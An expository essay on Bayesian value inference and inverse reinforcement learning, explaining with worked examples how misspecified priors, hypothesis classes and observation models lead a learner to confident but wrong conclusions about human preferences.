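# Misspecified priors, hypothesis classes and observation models in value inference

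## How a Bayesian learner infers values and what it assumes

Value inference means estimating what a person wants from their choices, demonstrations, corrections or ratings. Artificial intelligence researchers are interested in it because designers who write down an objective by hand usually leave something out, and a capable machine will then pursue the incomplete version. A machine that infers the objective avoids that mistake, but it must start with a list of objectives the person might have, an initial probability for each, and an assumption about how a person with a given objective behaves, any of which can be wrong.

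Researchers usually express an objective as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in 1998, instead infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Usually, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example in which an agent keeps returning to one state, where it randomly either stays or moves to one of two others. A high reward at any of the three would explain the agent's behaviour. They concluded that the learner should keep a probability distribution over reward functions rather than pick one.

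### One choice, one update

Let θ stand for the parameter that singles out one reward function, and let the hypothesis class be the set of all values of θ to which the learner gives any probability. The prior P(θ) is the learner's probability for each before it sees any behaviour. Given data D, Bayes' rule yields the posterior:

P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) × P(θ) / Σ P(D | θ′) × P(θ′)

where the sum runs over every θ′ in the class. The term P(D | θ) is the observation model, also called the likelihood: how probable this behaviour would be if θ were the person's true objective. Nothing in Bayes' rule supplies it. The designer has to.

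Ramachandran and Amir used a model that is still standard, Boltzmann rationality. In a situation s, the person chooses action a with probability

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β × Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′; θ))

Here Q is the total discounted future reward the person can expect if she takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The sum is over all the actions available to her. The parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity, her probability of taking the best action approaches 1.

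Take a household robot that can clean a floor in two ways, fast and loud or slow and quiet. It considers two hypotheses about its owner. If she mainly wants speed, fast cleaning is worth 1 to her and quiet cleaning 0. If she mainly wants quiet, quiet cleaning is worth 2 and fast cleaning 0. The robot starts with probability 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on quiet, and then she presses the button for quiet cleaning. With β = 1, an owner who wants speed would do this with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27, and an owner who wants quiet with probability e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88. So

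P(quiet | button) = (0.3 × 0.88) / (0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.27) ≈ 0.58

One press has nearly doubled the robot's probability, but the size of the change depends heavily on β. With β = 3, the same press raises the probability to about 0.90, because a careful chooser's actions are more informative. With β = 0, the probability stays at 0.3.

The Boltzmann model has some support as a description of people. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites studies in which the model predicted human actions and allowed accurate learning from human demonstrations. But it is only an approximation. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point to detectable differences between data from human subjects and data that researchers synthesise from the standard models. Ramachandran and Amir also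 assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward, is not exploring, and does not change her way of acting as she goes along. Someone still learning the task violates the last assumption.

### Why uncertainty might keep a machine cautious

Russell makes the best-known argument for building machines on this pattern in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should begin uncertain what those preferences are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Bayesian IRL fits this description closely. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the prior represents the initial uncertainty, the demonstrations supply the information, and the posterior guides what the machine does.

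Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned the idea into a game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Later writers call it an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the θ that determines it. Both know the prior over θ. The robot serves the human's preferences without adopting them as its own, so if it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should bring them coffee rather than want coffee for itself. Because they share a reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, so no programmer has to add teaching or learning as a separate goal.

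The cleaning robot example shows why a Bayesian learner would ask questions. Before the button press, fast cleaning has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and quiet cleaning 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the robot cleans fast. If it could first get a truthful answer to "speed or quiet?", it would choose correctly in either case, and the expected value would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. The answer raises the expected value by 0.6, so the robot should ask whenever asking reduces value by less than that. A similar argument supports accepting correction. If a person who knows what is good for her tells the robot to stop, her command is evidence that the plan was bad. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) prove that a robot facing a rational human never does better by disabling its off switch.

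I think of this as the strong part of the hope, though "I" has no place in the arithmetic.

A Bayesian learner hedges less automatically than it asks questions. In an example from the 2016 paper on assistance games, a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each for a person who values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The mixed batch is worth 50 whatever θ is, and 90 paperclips are worth 90θ. A robot that maximises expected value therefore makes the mixed batch only if its average estimate of θ lies between 4/9 and 5/9. Outside that range it makes only one product, however uncertain it is. Ramachandran and Amir proved the general result that, when no more evidence is coming, the policy with the smallest expected loss is the best policy for the average reward function. Russell accepts this but replies that the averaging is invalid if the machine can still learn more. Maximising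 expected value thus gives the machine a reason to ask and to accept correction, as long as it expects informative answers, but a stronger tendency to hedge requires something beyond maximising expected value.

In inverse reward design (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), the robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted. It then plans in a risk-averse way, given the range of things the designer might have wanted. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises experiments in which this reduced the chance of undesirable behaviour.

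Current language-model training mostly lacks this kind of protection. Developers usually fit a reward model to people's comparisons of two answers by maximum likelihood. This gives a point estimate and, as *RewardUQ* (2026) notes, ignores the uncertainty from limited data. The usual choice model, Bradley–Terry, is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1.

### Prior weights, hypothesis class, observation model

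According to Russell, a robot playing an assistance game will be of non-negative value to people under certain assumptions about the "support and bias" of its prior. The support is the set of hypotheses with positive probability, which is the hypothesis class, and the bias concerns how the prior distributes probability among them. The argument for the robot accepting correction also assumes that people act effectively on their preferences, which is an assumption about the observation model. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

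Suppose the robot's manufacturer studied homes that stand empty all day and gave the quiet hypothesis a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, but this owner works nights and sleeps in the afternoon. The prior weights are bad, but the robot's hypotheses still include the true one. Each press of the quiet button multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.88/0.27, or about 3.3, so six presses in a row raise its probability above one half. Before the first press, the robot has almost no reason to ask, because a truthful answer is worth only 0.002, compared with 0.6 under the original prior. That value rises to about 0.2 after four presses.

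*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a gap in the hypothesis class. A robot arm is carrying cups for someone who wants them close to the table, and the person pushes the arm down. None of the robot's candidate objectives includes distance from the table, so none captures the reason for the push. The Bayesian update still treats the push as evidence about which candidate is correct, because it assumes that one of them is.

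The observation model fails if the quiet button sits beside the door and an owner who wants speed hits it out of habit on her way out. Both hypotheses are on the robot's list, and its prior probability of 0.7 for speed was reasonable. But the robot assumes that people press a button because they want what it does, so after six presses it gives the quiet hypothesis a probability of about 0.998, and each further press makes it more confident in this wrong answer.

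Skalse and Abate define this last kind of error precisely. A behavioural model is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. The learner inverts one such model, which is misspecified if it differs from the one that generates the person's behaviour. Their analysis assumes throughout that the true reward function is in the class under consideration, which separates errors about behaviour from errors caused by leaving the true reward function out of the class.

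The boundary between the hypotheses and the observation model is partly the designer's choice. In the assistance game of *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a person's "type" covers both her tastes and the limits of her rationality, so the robot can be unsure about both. This moves part of the observation model into the hypotheses, but the larger set of hypotheses can also leave out possibilities. A game with two active players complicates inference further. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what the robot should infer from one action depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done in other circumstances.

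A Bayesian learner can still perform well despite some errors of this sort. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. They drew the true rewards from Gaussian distributions but gave the learner a uniform prior. The agents it observed also did not follow the Boltzmann model. One had learned its behaviour by trial and error and stopped short of the optimum, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The learner still recovered rewards and policies substantially better than the earlier IRL algorithm used for comparison. These simulated agents mostly pursued their rewards competently, and the learner could assign a separate reward to every state. The result therefore suggests that the method can tolerate mild errors in the prior and the observation model, but it has little bearing on objectives missing from the hypothesis class.

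### Realizability

Realizability is the assumption that at least one hypothesis in the class is true. For a value learner, this means that some combination of reward function and observation model must reproduce how the person actually behaves. If no combination does, the learner is misspecified, even if one of its reward functions is correct.

Experiments often guarantee realizability by construction. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled assistance games from around ten possible objectives or fewer to about 10^400, a real advance in what a learner can handle. But the experimenters sampled the true objective from a distribution they had defined beforehand, so it was certain to be in the hypothesis class. A real person's objective may not be, because even a class that large can omit a consideration that matters to that person.

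In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguishes between problems that the term "bad prior" can blur together. In one case, the hypothesis class contains the true utility function but the prior gives it too little weight, as with the night worker's wish for quiet. Evidence can then raise its probability, provided that the observation model is sound and the evidence can distinguish it from its rivals. Demski doubts, however, that modest weight is enough protection under heavy optimisation.

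The true utility function may be missing from the learner's hypothesis class. Its prior probability is then zero, and since Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, its posterior probability stays zero after any amount of evidence. The probabilities of the remaining hypotheses still sum to one, and they can concentrate on a false one. A robot with no hypothesis in which a person values quiet also expects to gain nothing from asking about noise, and it may be unable to represent the answer.

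There may also be no single true utility function to include. Someone torn between a job abroad and a life near her ageing parents might prefer neither, and still be undecided if the job paid £500 more. If the two options had equal utility, the extra £500 would make her choose the job, so her preferences can't be described by giving each option a single number. Philosophers and economists call such preferences incomplete. Adding more utility functions to the class does not help, because each of them also gives every option a single number. Related problems arise when preferences change over time or when a machine serves several people who disagree, and Russell lists both among the open questions for his approach. When a true function exists but is missing from the class, one can ask how far the learner's best hypothesis falls short of it. Demski writes that without a true function, it is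 unclear how even to ask how well the learner is doing.

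## How a learner becomes confident in a false hypothesis

A bad prior usually loses its influence as evidence comes in. The robot that initially gave its owner's wish for quiet a probability of 1 in 1,000 changed its conclusion after only six button presses. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that the prior's influence shrinks this way in models with a fixed, finite number of parameters. It therefore treats a wrong model as the more troublesome error, although researchers have historically paid more attention to the prior. When the model is misspecified, more data tends to make the learner more confident in a false hypothesis.

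### Log odds and KL divergence

Suppose that observations x₁, …, xₙ come independently from a true distribution q, and that a learner compares two hypotheses, A and B, neither of which has to equal q. Write A(x) for the probability that hypothesis A gives to observation x. Each observation multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, so in logarithms the evidence adds up:

ln [P(A | D) / P(B | D)] = ln [P(A) / P(B)] + Σ ln [A(xᵢ) / B(xᵢ)]

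By the law of large numbers, the average term in the sum approaches its expected value under q. KL divergence gives that value a useful form. The divergence of A from the truth is

KL(q‖A) = Σ q(x) × ln [q(x) / A(x)]

which is the average log-likelihood lost per observation by using A in place of q. It is zero if A matches q and positive otherwise. Subtracting the divergence of A from that of B cancels the terms that involve only q and leaves the expected value of ln [A(x) / B(x)]. After n observations, then,

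log odds of A over B ≈ log prior odds + n × [KL(q‖B) − KL(q‖A)]

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, use the same argument to explain why KL divergence is the right measure of distance for a Bayesian learner. The prior enters the formula once, while the gap between the divergences enters n times. The speed at which the odds move depends only on this gap. They move towards A equally fast whether A is true and B is off by 0.1 nats per observation (one nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7), or A is off by 5 nats and B by 5.1.

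Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates in a set he called the asymptotic carrier. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, describe this set as the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If there is only one such hypothesis, the posterior concentrates on it. Statisticians call this hypothesis the KL projection of the truth onto the class, or the pseudo-true parameter.

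Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to much richer classes and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates. The speed depends on how much prior probability lies close to the best available hypothesis and on how complex the class is. On their rough interpretation, the posterior converges to the best available hypothesis at the best rate the model allows. So a learner can't rely on slow convergence to reveal that the truth is missing from its class.

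### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose a coin's true chance of heads is 0.5, but the learner considers only 0.4 and 0.7, with equal prior probability. The divergences are about 0.020 nats per toss for 0.4 and 0.087 for 0.7, a gap of 0.067. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds in favour of 0.4 are about 800 to 1, and after 200 tosses with 100 heads they exceed 600,000 to 1. In about 4% of runs, luck in the first 100 tosses pushes the learner's probability for 0.7, the worse hypothesis, above 99%. After 1,000 tosses, 0.7 is ahead in fewer than 1 run in 2,000.

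At that point the learner has seen around 500 heads, where its favoured hypothesis predicts 400 with a standard deviation of about 15. Anyone who tested the 0.4 hypothesis on its own would reject it. But the learner compares it only with 0.7, which fits worse, so the posterior favours 0.4 more strongly as the tosses continue.

The quiet button beside the door works the same way. The robot expects an owner who wants speed to press it 27% of the time and one who wants quiet to press it 88% of the time, which puts the break-even rate at about 60%. If the owner presses the button more often than that, for any reason, the log odds drift towards quiet. Suppose she wants speed but habit raises her rate to 70%. Each cleaning then adds about 0.29 nats on average, and after 30 typical cleanings the robot has gone from a probability of 0.7 on speed to odds of more than 2,000 to 1 on quiet. She chose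 fast cleaning nine times in those 30, while the quiet hypothesis predicts between three and four, but the update includes no check for this misfit. The same thing happens when a person cares about some feature that all the robot's hypotheses lack.

The coin learner can only become less confident in 0.4 by shifting probability to another hypothesis in its class. Suppose we add a third hypothesis, 0.5, with a prior probability of only 1%. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the odds of 0.5 over 0.4 exceed 10 million to 1.

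*True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that a learner whose prior explicitly allows the model to be wrong stays uncertain about the parameter even when it knows the distribution of the data perfectly. The priors it finds that would justify full confidence in the pseudo-true value assume that the model is certainly wrong, but by an amount that shrinks to zero, and they must make large errors very improbable. Mixing in even a tiny share of a prior that gives larger errors more probability can remove the justification. Ordinary Bayesian updating on a fixed class produces the same full confidence even if nobody has defended those assumptions.

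### Credible intervals with the wrong coverage

When the hypotheses form a continuous range, a learner usually reports its uncertainty as a credible interval, a range that holds, say, 95% of its posterior probability. If the model is correct and reasonably smooth, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that, with plenty of data, a 95% credible interval also contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, show that when the model is wrong, the posterior still approaches a normal curve, but it is centred near the KL-minimising value and its width need not match how much the estimate varies between samples.

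For example, a learner estimating an average might assume that measurements have variance 1 when the real variance is σ². After n measurements, its 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the sample mean, but the standard deviation of the sample mean is σ/√n. The interval contains the true average only about 49% of the time if σ is 3, and nearly always if σ is one half. Collecting more data doesn't change either figure, because the interval and the real error shrink at the same rate. Depending on σ, the probability that the interval contains the true average can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

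The interval in this example has the right centre because the KL-minimising value is the true average, but in other cases the centre can be wrong. Suppose the learner with the fair coin allows any chance of heads from 0.6 to 0.9, with a uniform prior. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, 95% of its posterior lies between 0.600 and about 0.607. The interval looks very precise, but it can never contain the true value of 0.5, however many times the coin is tossed. Tempered updating, which raises the likelihood to a power below one, would widen the interval, but it would still start at 0.6.

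Some wrong models still give a good estimate of the quantity that matters. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) show that a learner fitting a curve to noisy data can wrongly assume normally distributed errors and still converge on the right curve under suitable conditions. Whether a value learner can also recover from a wrong assumption depends on whether the error affects how its model distinguishes one objective from another. Habitual button-pressing causes this kind of error, because the robot interprets each press as a preference.

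### Two hypotheses that are equally wrong

Now suppose the learner with the fair coin considers 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of heads. Both have the same divergence from the truth, so the average drift in the log odds is zero. Each head adds ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 to the log odds in favour of 0.6, and each tail subtracts the same amount. The log odds therefore follow a random walk, whose typical distance from its starting point grows with √n, where n is the number of flips.

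Suppose a learner tosses a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, initially equally likely, that the probability of heads is 0.6 or that it is 0.4. Twelve more heads than tails give 0.6 a probability above 99%, whether the learner has tossed the coin 100 times or 10,000. In 10,000 tosses, that means 5,006 heads and 4,994 tails, which is strong evidence that the coin is close to fair. At 100 tosses, one of the two hypotheses exceeds 99% in about 27% of runs. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, calculate that this share rises to about 73% at 1,000 tosses, 91% at 10,000 and more than 99% at a million. In a large group of learners, about half would end up almost certain that the coin favours heads and the rest almost certain that it favours tails, even though it is fair.

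Berk had already shown that when several hypotheses tie for the smallest divergence, the posterior need not settle into a fixed distribution over them. Yang and Zhu call the case "ugly" when the tied hypotheses make different predictions, as 0.4 and 0.6 do. The posterior then goes to 0 or 1 in almost every large dataset. In their milder "bad" case, the best versions of two hypotheses coincide. For example, someone might weigh objects on a fair balance to find out whether its bias is negative or positive. The best-fitting bias under either hypothesis is zero, so with enough data the two make the same predictions, yet the posterior still varies at random from dataset to dataset. If the learner has the measurement variance right, the posterior is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If the learner overstates the precision of the measurements, values near 0 and 1 become the most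 common.

Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties can mislead a learner for a long time. Yang and Zhu replace 0.4 with 0.42, which is slightly less wrong than 0.6, so its probability must eventually approach 1. Yet after 1,000 tosses, 0.6 has a probability above 99% in 14.8% of datasets, and this happens in more than 1% of datasets at every sample size from 36 to 11,611. The drift towards the better hypothesis grows in proportion to the number of tosses, n, and the random spread in proportion to √n, so when the gap between the hypotheses is small, the drift takes many tosses to exceed the spread. Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". The problem depends on the hypotheses erring in opposite directions, and it disappears when they compare 0.4 with 0.42, which are both too low.

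### Overconfident evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why the Bayesian methods biologists use to infer evolutionary trees from genetic sequences so often return near-certainty. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, used 739 positions from 11 genes and gave the most probable tree a probability of 0.9999. Biologists now commonly report the probability of a branch only when it is below 100%, because most estimates are 100%. Some of this confidence must be spurious, since analyses of the same species can strongly support conflicting trees depending on whether they use protein sequences or the DNA that encodes them.

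In simulations, researchers generate sequences from a "star tree", in which all the lineages split at the same moment, then use the method to choose among three trees in which two lineages split off together. None of the three deserves more support than the others, so many biologists expected each to get about one third. Instead, one tree sometimes gets strong support, which biologists call the star-tree paradox.

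Some researchers thought that the effect would vanish in very long sequences, because the method gave every tree equal support when they fed it the exact frequencies that an infinite sequence would have. Steel and Matsen (2007), in *The Bayesian 'star paradox' persists for long finite sequences*, proved otherwise for three species. For any level below 1, the chance that a given tree's posterior probability exceeds that level does not go to zero as the sequences grow. Using exact frequencies removes the random fluctuations that cause the effect, much as feeding the coin learner exactly half heads would keep it at 50%.

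Steel and Matsen's proof assumes that the learner has the right model of how sequences change. Yang and Zhu simulated a harder case with four species, in which positions in the sequence evolve at different rates but the learner assumes a single rate. Theory predicts that with enough data, one of the three possible trees will get a probability of nearly 100%, and that each is equally likely to be that tree. The simulations confirmed this. Yang and Zhu then simulated data from one of the three trees, with a very short internal branch, while the learner still assumed a single rate. With 10,000 positions, the method rejected the true tree at the 1% level in 25.0% of datasets and accepted a false one in 16.6%.

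These simulations show that a wrong model is enough to produce the effect. Yang and Zhu infer only that it "may be a major factor" in the confident trees in published work. They also consider a rival explanation, that neighbouring positions evolve together and so carry less information than the method assumes. If so, the problem should be worse in protein-coding genes, but the evidence suggests the opposite.

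Yang and Zhu argue that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is a bad property in a method of inference. They grant that a committed Bayesian may have a legitimate reply, which is that the method worked and the user made the mistake by leaving out the truth. That reply is little help to someone who has built a value learner, because the missing objective is the one they did not think of.

### When the learner's actions choose its data

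Unlike a learner predicting coin flips, a household robot influences the evidence it receives, because its owner can complain about fast cleaning only if the robot cleans fast. The hypothesis that fits best then depends on what the learner does, which depends on what it believes.

Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. True average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price brings in more revenue, 68 compared with 20. The monopolist believes that average sales follow a straight line, a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits both prices has a = 42 and b = 4, both outside those limits.

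Suppose the seller always charges 2. The line with a = 40 and b = 3 fits those sales perfectly, but it also predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, for revenue of 100, so he switches. After he switches, he sees sales of 2. Several of his lines fit that result, and all of them imply that he should go back to charging 2. He never settles on either price, because the sales he sees at each one lead him to believe that the other would earn more.

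Esponda and Pouzo define a Berk–Nash equilibrium as a resting point for such a learner, where its behaviour is optimal given its belief, and that belief puts all its probability on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the data that the behaviour generates. Every game in their framework has at least one such equilibrium, and if behaviour settles down, it settles on one. The monopolist's only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other, while believing that a = 40 and b = 10/3. That belief predicts sales of about 6.7 at the high price, more than three times the true figure, but it reduces his average revenue only from 68 to 66.7.

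In their instructor example, an instructor praises or criticises a student after one performance and then watches the next. The two performances are independent, so her feedback has no effect. But she doesn't allow for regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. If she criticises every below-average performance, the next one is better by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, and she concludes that criticism works. Praise appears to do harm for the same reason. She becomes too critical, and the less she minds giving undeserved criticism, the more of it she gives. More experience doesn't correct her mistake, because she attributes every ordinary recovery to her criticism.

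Beliefs can also fail to settle. In 1991 the economist Yaw Nyarko described a seller who switches for ever between two prices, for much the same reason as Esponda and Pouzo's monopolist. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack add a third option and find that patience makes the problem worse. Their seller can choose −1, 0 or 1, on a scale they picked to simplify the algebra, and considers two hypotheses about profit. The first predicts a profit of 1 from choosing 1, and the second predicts −3. The true average is −1.3, which is closer to −3, so choosing 1, the best action under the first hypothesis, produces evidence for the second. Likewise, choosing −1, the best action under the second, produces evidence for the first. Choosing 0 gives no evidence either way, because both hypotheses predict the same profit there.

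A sufficiently impatient seller eventually settles on 0 and stays evenly divided between the hypotheses. A sufficiently patient one judges the information worth the immediate loss, so it keeps trying 1 and −1 indefinitely and never reaches a conclusion. Choosing 0 actually earns −0.3 on average and the other options −1.3, so the patient seller does permanently worse. If its hypothesis class had contained the truth, a patient enough seller would very probably have learned enough to act well. Here it keeps gathering information that can't settle its question, although seeking information was supposed to be one of the benefits of uncertainty.

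A learner doesn't have to be patient to fail to converge. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies learners that use Thompson sampling, where the learner draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. It attributes their failure to converge to the feedback between beliefs, actions and evidence. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) constructs cycles in correctly specified settings, so a cycle doesn't prove that the learner's model is wrong.

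The prior can regain some of its importance when the learner chooses its own data. In *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020) show that, for each Berk–Nash equilibrium of certain strict forms, suitable initial beliefs make it the long-run outcome with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If there are several such equilibria, two learners with the same hypothesis class in the same world can therefore settle into different errors because their priors differ.

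### How little Bayes' rule rules out

When a learner updates by Bayes' rule with a correct observation model, its posterior, averaged over everything it might observe, must equal its prior. Economists call this constraint Bayes plausibility. A robot that starts by assigning a probability of 0.3 to quiet can't expect to end up at 0.99 whatever it observes.

Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, studies how much Bayes' rule still constrains beliefs when the observation model may be wrong. He shows that a pattern of beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule, under some model of the signals, if the prior contains a grain of the average posterior, meaning that the prior is a mixture of the average posterior and some other distribution. If there are finitely many possibilities and the prior gives each of them positive probability, essentially every pattern of beliefs meets this condition.

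The household robot can easily meet the condition. Suppose it believes that an owner who wants quiet presses the button 99% of the time and an owner who wants speed presses it only 0.43% of the time. If its prior probability for quiet is 0.3, one press raises that to 0.99. If the button actually registers a press after every cleaning, the robot will end up 99% sure of quiet in every home, including those where the owner wants speed. Each robot follows Bayes' rule exactly, yet behaves as if it had been programmed to reach that conclusion.

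Molavi concludes that testing whether someone updates by Bayes' rule may not be feasible in many settings, and that many rules that look non-Bayesian are indistinguishable from Bayesian updating with a wrong model. A wrong observation model can lead a learner to almost any conclusion within its hypothesis class, but there are limits. When the possibilities are unbounded, the posterior can't have heavier tails than the prior, so it can't give far more weight to extreme values. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) summarises Molavi's result as requiring the average posterior to be absolutely continuous with respect to the prior, so a prior probability of zero stays at zero.

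## When evidence overrides the prior and when it does not

Absolute continuity is also the condition in the best-known theorem on when evidence overrides a prior, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If two people watch the same events and initially agree on what is possible, their forecasts eventually converge, however far apart their initial probabilities were. Bayesians often cite this result against the complaint that a prior is only one person's opinion. It gives designers of value learners limited assurance that a bad prior will be a temporary problem, because the condition is demanding and the theorem concerns forecasts of what the learner will observe. Accurate forecasts may still leave open what the person wants.

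### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Let P and Q be the probabilities that two agents give to whole infinite sequences of observations x₁, x₂, …. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, if every event that has probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe priors that meet the condition as agreeing on what events are possible. After n observations, the gap between the two agents' forecasts is

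dₙ = the largest value of |P(E | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(E | x₁, …, xₙ)|

where E can be any event in the rest of the sequence, however distant. The gap lies between 0 and 1. The theorem, which the economics lecture QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* proves in full, is that if Q ≪ P, then dₙ → 0 with probability 1 according to Q.

For example, suppose Quinn is certain that a coin lands heads 75% of the time, while Pat gives equal probability to 75% and 30%. After 20 tosses with 15 heads, Pat's odds in favour of 75% are about 5,400 to 1. The gap dₙ equals the probability Pat still gives to 30%, which is now below 0.0002. Quinn was certain from the start that their beliefs would converge, but Pat began with an even chance that the coin landed heads 30% of the time, in which case Quinn would have kept predicting 75% forever. For both to be certain of agreement, P ≪ Q must also hold.

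The theorem is easiest to understand when P contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives Q itself some positive prior probability c. P's probability for any run of observations is then at least c times Q's, so its log-likelihood can never be more than ln(1/c) below Q's. If c = 1/1,000, the gap is at most 6.9 nats, however many observations there are. If P's forecasts stayed worse than Q's by a fixed average amount, the gap would eventually exceed that limit. The general proof shows that the ratio of Q's probability for the observations so far to P's settles at a positive, finite number. Once the ratio has settled, new observations no longer favour either agent, so their forecasts must be nearly the same.

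Absolute continuity fails if Pat is certain that the chance of heads is 30% and Quinn is certain that it is 75%. Both think every finite sequence of heads and tails is possible, but Quinn is certain that the long-run share of heads will be 75%, and Pat gives that event probability zero. Neither ever updates, so their forecasts for the next toss always differ by 0.45, and dₙ stays at 1. Absolute continuity also fails for the learner that considered only 0.4 and 0.7 for a fair coin, because it gave probability zero to a long-run share of one half, so the theorem does not apply to it.

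Even a prior that covers every possible bias can fail the condition. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic and an optimist who initially expect heads about 11% and 89% of the time, with their probability spread continuously over all values between 0 and 1. Their forecasts slowly merge with each other. With a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, dₙ falls from 0.99 to 0.23 after 600 tosses. But a continuous prior gives probability zero to any exact value, including 0.65, so the gap between either agent's forecasts and the true process stays at 1. This gap again comes from an exact long-run share of heads, which nobody ever observes. Both agents' forecasts for the next toss still converge to 0.65.

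Most decisions need only forecasts of the near future, so *Compatible measures and merging* (1996) defines a weaker form of merging that covers only near-future events. A robot choosing how to clean the floor today, for example, can manage with forecasts about this week.

### Priors that swamp the data

In simple problems, enough evidence overrides the prior. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) shows this for a die with a fixed number of sides. If the prior is suitably spread over the possibilities, the posterior concentrates near the observed proportions as rolls accumulate, for every sequence of rolls.

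In more complicated problems, evidence may not override the prior. Joseph Doob proved in the 1940s that a Bayesian's posterior will concentrate on the true parameter, except possibly for a set of parameter values to which her prior gives probability zero. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, ask what happens if the truth lies in that set. In smooth problems with finitely many parameters, the posterior still concentrates on the truth as long as the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it, however small. With infinitely many parameters, this condition no longer guarantees that the posterior will concentrate on the truth.

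In 1963 Freedman studied a die with infinitely many sides, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. He constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, yet whose posterior concentrates on a different one. This is possible because two distributions can count as neighbours even when the probabilities they give to rare outcomes differ by a large factor. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) point out in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that the posterior can be very sensitive to those outcomes.

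Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would use such a prior, so Diaconis and Freedman took one that a practising statistician had proposed for an ordinary task, estimating a quantity from repeated measurements with an unknown error distribution. The prior over error distributions is a Dirichlet process, a standard choice that gives some probability to every neighbourhood of every distribution, here adapted to symmetric errors. It is centred on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. For some true error distributions with three peaks, the estimate is nearly the same as if the learner had been certain that the errors were Cauchy.

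Suppose, for simplicity, that half the measurements are 2 units too high and half are 2 units too low. A learner certain that errors follow a Cauchy distribution picks the value t that minimises the average of ln(1 + (x − t)²) over the measurements x. The true value, midway between the two clusters, gives an average of ln 5 ≈ 1.61. A value 1.73 units to either side gives about 1.39, because the distribution's heavy tails let the learner fit one cluster closely and treat the other as outliers. As data accumulate, the estimate keeps jumping between too high and too low, much as the posterior did for the fair coin when the learner considered only 0.4 and 0.6. The average of the measurements would have converged to the true value.

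A prior that looks neutral can be riskier than one that does not. Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, study a learner that predicts a noisy number from a list of yes-or-no features, without knowing how many of the features matter. Its estimates converge to the truth, whatever it is, if the prior for each possible number of features is a standard normal distribution, but usually fail to do so if that prior is flat. A robot that learns from a person's ratings which features of a situation she cares about faces a similar problem.

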